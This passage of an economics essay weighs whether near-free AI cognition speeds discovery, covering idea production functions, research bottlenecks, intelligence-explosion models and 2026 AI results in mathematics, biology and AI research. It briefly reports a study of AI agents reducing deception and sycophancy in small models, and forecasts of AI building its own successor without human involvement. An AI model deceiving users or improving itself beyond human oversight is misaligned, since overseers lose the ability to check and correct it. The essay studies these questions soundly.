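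Many former colleagues objected, and *Economic policy vets see risks in AI overreliance* (Irwin, 2026) collects their replies. Jared Bernstein, who chaired the council under President Biden, said officials want to know how a new figure fits the president's agenda and that day's trip to Iowa. He doubted that AI would ever read a room well. Casey Mulligan, who served on the council's staff in Trump's first term, had built AI tools at two federal offices and found the offices needed more economists, because faster research increased demand for it. Claudia Sahm, a former Federal Reserve economist who also worked at the council, listed what Furman's staff went on to do, such as founding the Yale Budget Lab and running economic policy at the Treasury.

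In her Bloomberg Opinion reply, which 凤凰网's *“用AI换掉20个经济学家”引论战* (2026) summarises in Chinese, Sahm says she thinks the council's most valuable work is stopping bad ideas. Kenneth Arrow, who later won the Nobel prize, used to say that the most valuable thing he ever did was write a memo against widening the Panama Canal with atomic bombs, while on the council's staff in the 1960s. The chair and members are political appointees. Many staff economists are on leave from universities or the Federal Reserve, so they have less to lose by saying no, and in her experience they say it more often. The three appointees would make up almost a third of a council of ten, but less than a tenth of a council of 35.

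Furman concedes some of this in his reply. He regrets choosing such a provocative example, and says only that his view is not obviously wrong. The people who remained would talk constantly with economists inside and outside the government, who would challenge their ideas. That would replace some of the lost dissent, but outsiders can object only to plans they see. A future council could test Sahm's other claim, that AI models tend not to point out bad ideas, by giving a model old proposals, good and bad, and counting its objections. Furman is closer to his critics on the training of young economists than the quarrel suggests. He says he would not be who he is without that first job and the mentoring it brought.

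Furman also separates reproducing what the council did from working out what it should do in future, which he calls the more important question. The difference also affects his estimate, because anyone who asks AI to reproduce the council's 2016 brief on competition already knows that the topic deserved a brief, whereas in 2016 somebody had to decide that. Sahm gives an example from her time at the council. The president wanted to know why, seven years into the recovery, nearly half of Americans still could not cover a $400 emergency without borrowing or selling something. The economists had no good answer and spent weeks looking for one in memos and meetings. Sahm kept thinking about the question, and a few years later she was running the Federal Reserve survey that includes the $400 question.

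She believes AI would have sped up the data work without improving the answer, because nobody had an answer for it to find. That is too strong as a general rule, since AI now solves mathematical problems that nobody had solved. But a proof is far easier to check than an explanation of why families have no savings. If the council's main job is to find and pursue such questions, the useful comparison is between ten people with AI and 35 people with AI, whereas Furman's estimate compares ten people with AI to 35 without it.

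## Whether more thinking produces more discoveries

Furman's council advised presidents mostly by drawing on what economists already knew. Research adds to that knowledge, and growth economists attribute most of the long-run rise in living standards to research. Free contract review would raise output once, but if free cognitive labour made discoveries come faster, output could keep rising year after year.

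### The idea production function

Research effort, or research input, is what people put into the search for new knowledge, including researchers' time, instruments, materials and computing. In growth economics, an idea is knowledge that lets an economy produce more from the same labour and capital. A discovery is one particular finding, such as a theorem or a drug. Economists cannot count ideas directly, so they infer the stock of ideas from productivity. A celebrated theorem may add nothing to this stock for decades.

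The idea production function connects effort to ideas:

new ideas per year = ν × R^λ × A^φ

Here R is research input, A is the stock of ideas and ν (nu) is a constant. The power λ (lambda) measures how strongly the output of new ideas responds to research effort. If it is 1, twice the effort yields twice as many new ideas, and if it is lower, some of the extra researchers duplicate one another's work. The power φ (phi) measures whether existing ideas help or hinder the search for new ones. They help when they supply tools, as the microscope did for biology, and hinder when people have already made the easy discoveries, which economists call fishing out.

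Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of ideas, ν × R^λ × A^(φ − 1). If φ is below 1, this rate falls as the stock of ideas grows, unless research input keeps growing. Bloom and colleagues (2020), whose estimate Korinek and colleagues use, put 1 − φ at 3.1. By that estimate, once the stock doubles, it takes about 8.6 (2^3.1) times as much research to keep ideas growing at the same rate. For TFP to grow by 1 percent a year, research effort has to grow by 3.1 percent a year, which is about as fast as it has grown since the Second World War.

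Another reason ideas get harder to find is the burden of knowledge. As total knowledge grows, each researcher can master a smaller share of it and so specialises more narrowly. Ben Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, suggests that AI could ease this burden because it can draw on many fields at once. However, this would not change the fact that the easy discoveries have already been made.

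### Why the 2030 scenarios gain so little from research

Korinek and colleagues add AI to the equation through the research budget. They assume that research takes 3.5 percent of American GDP in 2024 and 4.1 percent in 2030, with or without AI. In their extreme scenario, AI makes GDP about 32 percent higher in 2030 than it would otherwise be, so research input is also about 32 percent higher.

In their model, λ is 1 and 1 − φ is 2.86. If research input stayed 32 percent higher permanently, the stock of ideas would eventually be about 10 percent larger than otherwise (1.32^(1/2.86) ≈ 1.10). By 2030 the gain is only 0.6 percent, because most of the extra research input arrives after 2027 and the added growth takes decades to accumulate. Without AI the stock of ideas grows by 1.67 percent a year, and 32 percent more research raises that to about 2.2 percent.

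This small effect depends on three assumptions. The first is that AI raises research input only by the same percentage as GDP, although AI might speed up research more than the average business because research involves a lot of thinking. The second is that physical tasks stay scarce in laboratories, as they do elsewhere. The third is that new ideas make workers more productive but do not improve AI. Korinek and colleagues call their innovation effects a likely lower bound, and say that the gain per use they assume already includes any gains from AI improving itself.

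### Free thinking in a laboratory

The assumption about research input is the easiest to relax. Suppose a laboratory spends £1 million a year, £700,000 of it on thinking (reading, planning, analysing results, writing) and £300,000 on running experiments. AI makes the thinking free and unlimited, but the laboratory still runs the same number of experiments. Under the weak-link formula with an elasticity of 0.5, its research input can rise at most 1/0.3 = 3.3-fold. Better planning and analysis get more out of each experiment, but only up to that limit. The limit is 1.7-fold at an elasticity of 0.3 and 37-fold at 0.75.

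But the laboratory has also saved £700,000. If it spends the money on experiments, it can run 3.3 times as many, each worth up to 3.3 times as much, so the ceiling rises to 11-fold. Ben Jones models this case, in which a research team splits a fixed budget in whatever way brings the fastest progress. Whether 3.3 or 11 is the better figure depends on the field. Biologists can order more cell cultures within weeks, but astronomers have no quick way to get another space telescope. If every laboratory wanted more experiments at once, technicians and instruments would become more expensive, and the gain would be closer to 3.3-fold.

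The next table shows the extra ideas, compared with an economy without AI, if every laboratory got the 3.3-fold rise at once and kept it. The calculation uses the equation from Korinek and colleagues.

| Years after the rise | Research input 32% higher | Research input 3.3 times as high |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 4% |
| 5 | 2% | 15% |
| 10 | 4% | 25% |
| 20 | 6% | 37% |
| 50 | 9% | 49% |
| Long run | 10% | 52% |

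With 3.3 times the research input, ideas would at first grow by about 5.6 percent a year instead of 1.67. Five years would produce as many new ideas as about 13 years would otherwise. Growth would then fall back towards its old rate, because every new idea makes the next one harder to find. Near-free cognitive labour on its own would therefore give a large but temporary boost, unless research input kept increasing.

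### How strongly experiments hold research back

The elasticity matters as much here as it does for the whole economy, and the evidence for research is somewhat more direct. Ben Jones and Ahmadpoor estimated how inputs combine in hundreds of scientific and technical fields. They found that the inputs were complements in every field, with the median corresponding to an elasticity of about 0.5. However, those inputs were people on a team, and nobody knows whether thinking and experiments combine in the same way. Amdahl's law in computer science, by which the slowest parts of a system limit its overall speed, also implies an elasticity of 0.5.

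Mark Daley works through the opposite case in Western University's *Research and the commodification of intelligence*, which he stresses is a thought experiment. It imagines a 2030 in which brilliant AI is as cheap as cloud storage. In his scenario, AI's research ability doubles every 16 months. If the elasticity of substitution between human and AI research labour (σ) is above one, laboratories' demand for people halves every 16/(σ − 1) months, or every 16 months when σ is 2. In wet laboratories, the decline stops at the number of people needed to handle specimens and meet safety rules.

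Daley's elasticity and Ben Jones's measure different things, so both men could be right. AI could replace a researcher almost perfectly at analysing data while analysis and experiments remained complements. Laboratories would then employ far fewer analysts but still have to wait for experiments on mice. Daley also expects the surge in AI-assisted papers to make reviewers' time and readers' attention scarce, so results would take longer to become ideas that other people use.

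### Marginal returns to intelligence

Economists call the extra output from one more unit of labour or land its marginal return. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei proposes asking about the marginal return to intelligence. More pilots add little to an air force that has run out of planes, and more intelligence may likewise add little to progress on some research problems.

Amodei lists five things that could limit progress when intelligence is plentiful. Cells and animals grow at their own speed, and many experiments have to follow one another. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where theorists have many theories and too few measurements to choose between them. Some systems are chaotic, so even a far better mind could predict them only slightly further ahead. Legal rules and habits slow work down, as in clinical trials, and the laws of physics cannot be changed. Over time, intelligence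 can overcome some of these limits, for instance by inventing a cell-culture test that replaces one on live animals.

Amodei guesses that AI better than Nobel laureates would bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in 5 to 10 years. He argues that perhaps one major discovery a year, usually a new tool such as gene editing, drives more than half of all progress in the field. The same few people often make these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or lengthy experiments. Many could also have been made earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes. Many of these discoveries do not depend on one another, so AI could pursue them at the same time.

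The CRISPR example is good evidence that insight was once in short supply, but hindsight makes it look stronger than it is. In the 1980s many other curiosities of bacteria looked just as promising, and researchers would have had to test them to learn which were useful. A cleverer researcher would have tested fewer of them, and the estimate depends on how many fewer.

Amodei doubts that AI could fit 100 years of progress into one, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Suppose a project takes seven and a half years, in five rounds of 12 months of thinking and 6 months of experiments. Free and instant thinking would cut that to two and a half years, a threefold gain, and any further speedup would require fewer rounds. He also thinks clinical trials do not rule out rapid progress, because much of their length comes from measuring the small benefits of drugs that barely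 work. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID in nine months.

Ben Jones quantifies the idea of marginal returns. The gain depends on how many research tasks AI can do, how good it is at them, and how strongly the other tasks hold progress back. In rich countries, about two thirds of research spending goes on people and one third on everything else, such as machines, materials and buildings. A 10 percent improvement in the machines would therefore speed up progress by only about 3 percent. The next table shows the largest gain that unlimited improvement could produce, assuming an elasticity of 0.5 and a fixed budget. Jones works out some of the cases, and the others follow from the same formula.

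| What becomes unlimited | Progress speeds up at most |
|---|---|
| Half of the machines and materials | 1.4-fold |
| All machines and materials | 2.25-fold |
| The same, and 25% of researchers' tasks | 4-fold |
| The same, and 50% of researchers' tasks | 9-fold |
| The same, and 90% of researchers' tasks | 225-fold |
| Half of the machines and materials, and 90% of researchers' tasks | 18-fold |

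Amodei's "country of geniuses in a datacentre" would have to take over about half of researchers' tasks to speed up progress tenfold, however clever the geniuses were and even if machines and materials were unlimited. If half of the spending on machines and materials stayed as it is, AI would have to take over about 78 percent of those tasks. Amodei's estimate for biology therefore requires AI or robots to do most of a laboratory's work, including much of the work at the bench. That is demanding but not absurd, since he imagines AI that designs experiments and either controls laboratory robots or tells people what to do.

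Ben Jones expects the biggest gains in fields such as pure mathematics and software design, where nearly every task is thinking, and much smaller ones in drug development and particle physics. Economists could estimate the share of tasks that are thinking in each field, which would be more informative than one figure for science as a whole.

All these calculations assume that enough ordinary researchers can replace a great one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) makes the good objection that, on the standard model, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led OpenAI's work on the first GPT models. Hardly anyone believes that. If researchers' quality matters separately from their number, a million copies of a mediocre model may discover little, while a slightly better model may find things that no number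 of copies of the old one would. In that case, the fact that productivity growth hasn't sped up despite decades of growth in the number of researchers is weaker evidence against Amodei than it looks.

### When AI does research on AI

The assumption that new ideas do not improve AI fails most clearly in AI research. A better algorithm lets the same chips run more automated researchers. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes a loop in which AI systems enlarge the research workforce, which then builds better AI systems.

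In the simplest version, let A be the efficiency of AI software and C the number of chips. If AI does all the research, research input is A × C, the number of AI researchers that the chips can run. The idea production function becomes

new ideas per year = ν × C^λ × A^(λ + φ)

Even with no new chips, the growth rate of A now rises over time if λ + φ is greater than 1. This is equivalent to λ/(1 − φ) being greater than 1, which means that extra researchers add more than fishing out takes away.

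Suppose λ is 1 and the first doubling of efficiency takes a year. If the ratio is 2, the next doubling takes about eight and a half months and the one after that takes six. At that rate of acceleration, infinitely many doublings fit into less than three and a half years. If the ratio is 0.5, the next doubling takes two years and the one after that takes four. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) uses the term "intelligence explosion" only for the case in which capabilities reach infinity in finite time. No real system would reach infinity, so in practice the explosive case means that progress speeds up until something else runs short.

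Economists can estimate the ratio by dividing the growth rate of ideas by the growth rate of research input. For the whole economy, Korinek and colleagues' figures give 0.35, far too low for an explosion. AI software may be different. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better software triples what a chip can do each year. If research input doubles every year, the ratio is log 3 divided by log 2, or about 1.6. If research input grows fourfold a year, roughly as fast as the supply of computing, the ratio is about 0.8. Whether the loop explodes may therefore depend on whether people or chips are the better measure of research input, which is not obvious.

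*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy with many sectors and finds that growth explodes if two feedback loops together outweigh diminishing returns. In the first loop, research in one sector can help the others, as when better software helps engineers design better chips, which then run more software research. In the second, higher output pays for more research. In a simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research, with only 5 percent automation in other sectors, leads to infinite growth within six years.

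Anton Korinek is an author of both this paper and the scenarios paper. Neither paper's result is a forecast, and the results differ because the papers make different assumptions. The scenarios assume that research never makes AI better, so the model cannot produce an explosion whatever numbers go into it. The simulation assumes that AI already does all software research, which is the assumption most people doubt.

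In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) estimates at least a 60 percent chance that an AI system could build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. Even if Clark is right about the date, AI progress would speed up from then on only if returns to AI research were high enough. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* gives rough odds that each of three feedback loops could sustain acceleration by itself, at about 50 percent for software, 65 percent for chip technology and 80 percent for chip production. It makes sense that chip production has the highest odds, since building a second chip factory takes no new idea, but factories take years to build, so this loop is also the slowest.

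The most serious objection is that AI research also needs experiments. Testing a new training method means training models with it, which takes chips and data. AI systems working as researchers also run on chips, so they compete with their own experiments for them. If the number of experiments stays fixed and the elasticity is below one, the laboratory's 3.3-fold ceiling applies to AI research too. More efficient software then adds AI researchers but no experiments to test their ideas, and the loop stalls.

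Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not prevent an explosion if automation advances fast enough. The ceiling formula shows why. With an elasticity of 0.5 and other inputs fixed, automating 90 percent of the work raises the ceiling to 10-fold, and automating 99 percent raises it to 100-fold. Faster automation can therefore relieve the bottleneck from tasks that only people can do, but it helps less with computing, because a test run uses chips however clever its designer is. More efficient software and a richer economy would help more with computing, since the first reduces the computing each test run needs and the second can buy more chips. However, the test runs that matter most may be as large as the newest models, in which case the computing they need would grow with the models. Evidence on how well small test runs predict the behaviour of large models would help to settle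 this.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* separates two ways in which AI research can improve AI. Higher efficiency gives more research per chip on tasks that AI already does, which is like adding more AI researchers. Higher capability lets AI take on new tasks. Without it, the tasks that AI can't do would limit progress however efficient AI became, so a measure that combines the two could show strong growth shortly before progress stalled.

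Amodei expects AI to help build better AI, but thinks the effect will be smaller than people imagine because the marginal returns to intelligence decrease. *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objects that Amodei gives no reason for progress to stop near the level of the best people. The objection is reasonable, because decreasing returns in biology, where experiments on mice limit the speed of research, do not imply decreasing returns in software. Amodei's forecast for biology could be about right even if his forecast for AI is too cautious.

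AI companies already report that AI speeds up their research. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* notes that some observers see this as the start of a self-improvement loop, while others see AI as an ordinary tool in work that people still run. Ordinary feedback loops are common, since better chips have long helped engineers design better chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* sets a stricter test for self-sustaining acceleration, which is that progress must speed up with no growth in staff or computing power. Computing power has been growing several-fold a year, so faster progress at an AI company would not by itself pass this test.

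## Discovery so far in mathematics, medicine and AI research

If Ben Jones is right that AI helps most where nearly all the work is thinking, mathematics should be ahead of drug development. How easily people can check a result also matters, because nobody can safely build on a discovery that might be wrong. The table compares four kinds of research on both properties. The entries are judgements, since nobody has measured either across the sciences.

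| Field | How much of the work is thinking | How people check a result |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and theoretical computer science | Nearly all | A computer checks a formal proof in hours, and experts check that it proves the right statement |
| AI research | Most, but new methods need test runs on chips | Test scores arrive within days, but it can take months to learn whether a method works in the largest models |
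| Finding new enzymes | The search through DNA data, but not the laboratory work | Experiments, which take weeks to years |
| Drug development | A small part | Trials in patients, which take years |

### The theorems of 2026

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, calls this the first time a language model resolved a fairly famous problem. By late November AI had helped settle two of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. In September OpenAI solved the first, the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns whether the equations of fluid flow can break down.

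The second was the Riemann hypothesis of 1859, which limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread. There are about 37.6 billion primes below one trillion, and the hypothesis implies that a standard formula estimates that number to within about 1.1 million. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. Williams reports that Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had recently guessed that a proof would come in 2050. Expert forecasters had given a 10 percent chance that any further Millennium problem would fall by the end of the year.

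The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for formal proofs. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it a day later, after four checks. The statement of the hypothesis was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, where experts had vetted it. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem is the one in Mathlib, and several separately written proof checkers accepted the proof. One of these checkers went through the whole proof in under 28 minutes (Sutherland, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

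Another result took longer to confirm. On 26 October OpenAI announced a proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. That is half of a third Millennium problem, and the other half, the "mass gap", was still open in late November.

OpenAI gave the proof to a committee of five outside experts led by the physicist David Gross, who withheld it during their review and accepted it in November. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) explains that, for this problem, a computer settles whether the formal proof is valid, and the hard part is establishing that the theorem proved is the one announced. The theorem OpenAI first offered was a little too weak to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills theory, so the committee wrote stronger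 tests, which the submission passed. The committee also complained that the submission did not properly credit the earlier work the construction builds on.

The Riemann proof took a day to certify because experts had vetted the statement years before. The Yang–Mills committee had to vet its statement itself, which took up to a month. On 25 November it released other OpenAI material that it had not yet reviewed, marked as unassessed. Even in mathematics, where results are easiest to check, human review is now the slowest part of checking.

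Translating a proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check it, also used to be slow. A community project to do this for Fermat's Last Theorem began in 2024, and Anthropic reports that Claude, working largely by itself, produced the first complete version in 11 days. In October OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, and the proof was translated into Lean by the next day. The conjecture implies several other central conjectures of the field in every dimension, including the Kakeya conjecture, about how little space is needed to turn a needle. Mathematicians had settled the Kakeya conjecture in three dimensions only in 2025. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, which included the local smoothing proof, also refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption about how hard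 certain logic puzzles are for any computer.

An internal Anthropic model refuted two similar assumptions. Computer scientists had assumed that the steps needed to find three numbers in a list that add up to zero, a problem called 3SUM, must grow roughly as the square of the list's length. They had also assumed that the steps needed to find the shortest path between every pair of points in a network must grow roughly as the cube of the number of points. In *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (2026), Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams lower the powers from 2 to 1.9992 and from 3 to 2.9995.

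On a list of a million numbers, the new exponent alone would save about 1 percent of the steps, so the result will not make any company's software faster. It matters for theory because researchers had used these assumptions to argue that many other problems, such as fitting one polygon inside another, cannot be solved much faster than by known methods. Those arguments no longer hold. This example shows why a run of famous theorems may not appear in productivity statistics soon, if ever.

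### What a theorem costs

The best evidence on price comes from 6 October, when OpenAI published results on 372 open problems at once (Williams counts 706 results). Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that a single agent produced almost all of the results, each from a single prompt.

Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, found that OpenAI had tried about 4,000 problems and published results on 372 of them, or roughly 9 percent. OpenAI classed 63 percent of the 372 as fully solved and another 27 percent as solved in special cases. Leech and colleagues estimated the computing cost at very roughly $100 to $1,000 per result. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, including them raises the cost to about $1,100 to $10,800 per published result. The upper figure is about two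 months' pay for a junior researcher earning $65,000 a year.

Checking the results is a large part of the full cost. About 42 percent came with a complete Lean proof, which left about 216 that people had to read. If an expert needs two weeks for each, that is about nine working years, or $900,000 at $100,000 a year. By comparison, the computing for all 4,000 attempts cost between $400,000 and $4 million. By 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal at the frontier of mathematics. Nobody had then confirmed that the Lean statements matched the original problems.

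In *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that OpenAI disclosed almost nothing about its method. He writes that the system could be a step towards general intelligence or a clever use of Lean in a field where a machine can verify the answers. His objection does not cast doubt on the theorems, but it is a good reason not to assume a similar speed-up in other sciences. Williams also raises the possibility that such ability does not extend far beyond abstract domains like mathematics and coding.

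### What people contributed

The amount of human help varied widely. According to Alpöge's account, summarised in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he guided the search for the Riemann proof from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened a proof the model had already found. For most of the October results, people chose the problems and wrote a prompt.

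Every one of these results also drew on earlier human work. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer says that OpenAI's solutions to two very different problems both used a favourite trick of his, from a paper with Sabine Braun. He was stunned, and called the solutions deeply creative. Ben Jones thought AI could ease the burden of knowledge through this kind of transfer.

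That makes credit harder to assign. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had worked with Alpöge on problems related to Navier–Stokes for almost a year, using both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. According to Willison, they made a breakthrough on 15 August, then learned that an OpenAI team was using a similar approach on a related problem. Buckmaster published a complaint about OpenAI's conduct along with a hurried version of their results. If mathematicians expect a company with more computing power to overtake them, they have less reason to share half-finished ideas, and AI systems would then have fewer new ideas to combine.

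### From proving to understanding

Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge's attempt to produce a readable version of the Riemann proof passed 250,000 pages, and that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranks three results announced on the same day by how far people had digested them. The result on the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, had a human-readable proof. The new Navier–Stokes result had a paper that people could follow in outline but still needed proper writing. The Riemann proof, which also covers a generalised form of the hypothesis, existed only in Lean.

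In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers of mathematics De Toffoli and Duede argue that this deprives the result of its value, because a proof must be something people can share, follow and learn from. "Empty" goes too far, since mathematicians have written hundreds of papers and books on what would follow if the hypothesis were true, and those conclusions are now theorems. But most mathematicians already expected the hypothesis to be true and hoped that a proof would bring new methods. Nobody can tell yet whether this one does.

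Tao (2026) used the Navier–Stokes problem to make the argument about methods in early September, before OpenAI announced its solution. An answer would hardly change weather forecasting, because engineers already know from experience how well their simulations work. The problem was valuable because solving it would prepare the next round of progress, and Tao worried that a mostly AI-generated solution could take away that benefit.

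The harm may be limited for two reasons. First, people can sometimes understand an AI proof quickly. The October release included the "quasi-Riemann hypothesis", a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported that, by 19 October, human experts had unpacked the proof, unlike other recent AI proofs. Second, future AI systems may be able to reuse a proof's methods even if no person understands them. Theorems would then keep coming, but people would have less and less idea of which problems are worth solving.

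Mathematicians' daily work is already changing. In September the blog Computational Complexity (2026) noted that researchers had begun to use a Lean proof as a time-stamp, claiming a theorem before writing it up in a form others could follow. OpenAI now calls its manuscripts "raw research data" and asks outside experts to act as shepherds who organise the work of understanding them. That work can be tedious. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen, a specialist, complains that one AI-written paper explains the routine set-up at length but introduces the crucial step deep inside without drawing attention to it. The Lean proof was no help in understanding the paper.

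*An experimental AI-math challenge* (Tao, 2026) proposes a different use, with mathematicians working with AI to explore why an argument succeeds. *The Future of Mathematics* (Avigad, 2026) finds the community's responses generally positive in tone, even though everyone expects daily professional life to change. *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that experts expect graduate students to feel the upheaval most, since they are only about to join the field. A doctoral student normally learns by spending years on an open problem of modest importance, and OpenAI's model solved hundreds of problems for perhaps a few thousand dollars each.

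### Medicine and biology

In biology, AI can do the searching, but people still have to run the experiments. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the gene-editing tool. The search took about 20,000 agent-hours, roughly the hours one person works full-time in ten years. As of early October, nobody knew what the system does, and finding out takes laboratory work.

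The discovery may not have been new either. In CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026), Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that people had guided the search to a greater extent than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic replied that it does not train Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team cannot see them. The dispute matters for estimates of AI's effect on discovery because, if a university team already had the result, the agents brought forward its announcement but added little knowledge.

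Drug discoveries take the longest to confirm. On 9 September 2026, Insilico Medicine gave the first patient a dose in a Phase 3 trial of rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring that the company found with AI. Phase 3 is the large final stage of testing before a company applies for approval. Insilico says this is the first Phase 3 trial of a drug discovered with generative AI, and the lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if all goes well.

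AI can remove only a small part of rentosertib's development time. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren et al., 2024) reports that it took about 18 months to get from choosing a biological target to choosing a candidate drug. The company chose the candidate in early 2021, so if regulators approve rentosertib around 2030, testing will have taken about nine years. If AI had made the first stage instant, the whole process would have been only about a seventh shorter.

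AI could do more for medicine by choosing better drug candidates. *Why 90% of clinical drug development fails* (Sun et al., 2022) gives the usual figure that nine in ten drugs entering human trials never reach patients. If AI raised the success rate from one in ten to one in five, the same number of trials would yield twice as many drugs. Rentosertib offers some encouragement. In a 12-week trial of 71 patients, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, those on the most effective dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity, while those on a placebo lost 20. But each group had fewer than 20 patients, and many drugs with good results in small trials fail in large ones. One drug in Phase 3 cannot show whether AI chooses successful candidates more often than chemists do.

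### AI research

Research on AI is mostly thinking and programming, and models now write much of the code. A Google DeepMind report is the most direct evidence of how this has affected the pace of progress. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the laboratory found no significant speed-up, even though AI wrote most of its production code. An internal index of its models' abilities had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

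The weak-link formula makes this less surprising. If code changes represented all of the laboratory's work, and the 12 percent that needed no human involvement became free, output would rise by about 14 percent at an elasticity of 0.5. That would be hard to notice when computing power is growing several-fold a year. AI also helps people with the other 88 percent, so the true gain is probably larger. But writing code faster does little to shorten a test run that occupies thousands of chips for a week.

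Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of DeepMind's leaders, seemed to disagree in an interview published on 29 November and reported by The News International. Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. Both statements can be true. Each improvement may have been harder to find than the last, so that the index kept rising at its old rate only because AI helped. AI's contribution may also have grown between the two statements. The October report deserves more weight because it uses an index tracked over time, while Kavukcuoglu's reported remark included no measurement. But the index is one company's assessment of its own models, and outsiders cannot check how well it measures progress.

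AI agents do research best when success has already been defined. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, 2026) describes work at Anthropic in which AI agents tried to reduce ten measurable faults in small open models, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. Because the faults were measurable, an agent could try a method, check the score and try again, much as a model searching for a proof can keep trying until Lean accepts one.

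This is strong evidence that AI can already do one valuable kind of research. There is less evidence that it can choose what to work on, since the best model was only modestly better than guessing at picking the research proposals that experts preferred. The results also come from small models. If the same methods work on the largest models, that would be better evidence of a speed-up than any count of code changes.

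### More papers, fewer topics

For the rest of science, most of the evidence concerns publishing. The most striking figure on discovery itself came in late 2024, when Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), reported that scientists in a company's materials laboratory had discovered 44 percent more materials with AI. Commentators cited the study widely, but MIT announced in May 2025 that it had no confidence in the data or the findings, so the study is not evidence for or against a speed-up.

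*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao et al., 2026, *Nature*) analysed 41 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not and received almost five times as many citations. But the research that used AI covered a range of topics about 5 percent narrower, and scientists engaged with one another's work 22 percent less. Hao and colleagues suggest that AI draws people towards questions with plenty of data. The threefold gap in output overstates what AI does for a given scientist, because ambitious and well-funded people probably adopt new tools first. Such differences between scientists are less likely to explain the narrowing, which matters because easy discoveries run out sooner in a crowded field.

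Language models also affect how much scientists write. *Scientific production in the era of large language models* (Kusumegi et al., 2025, *Science*) studied about two million preprints (papers posted before peer review) from 2018 to mid-2024. It identified AI-assisted writing from the text and compared scientists' output before and after they adopted it. Output rose by about a third on one large preprint server and by more than half on two others. The gains were largest for researchers who probably did not grow up speaking English, which suggests that much of the benefit came from removing a language barrier. Adopters also cited a wider range of earlier work, so searching with a language model may broaden scientists' reading even if analysing data with AI narrows their choice of topics.

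The same study found that among papers written without AI, those with more sophisticated prose had a better chance of journal publication. Among AI-assisted papers the relationship reversed, and the most polished writing tended to appear in weaker work. This is a problem for peer review because overloaded reviewers and editors have long used good writing as a quick sign of careful research. That sign is now misleading, just as submissions are rising, and outside mathematics reviewers have no proof checker to replace it.

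## How the gains are divided between workers and owners

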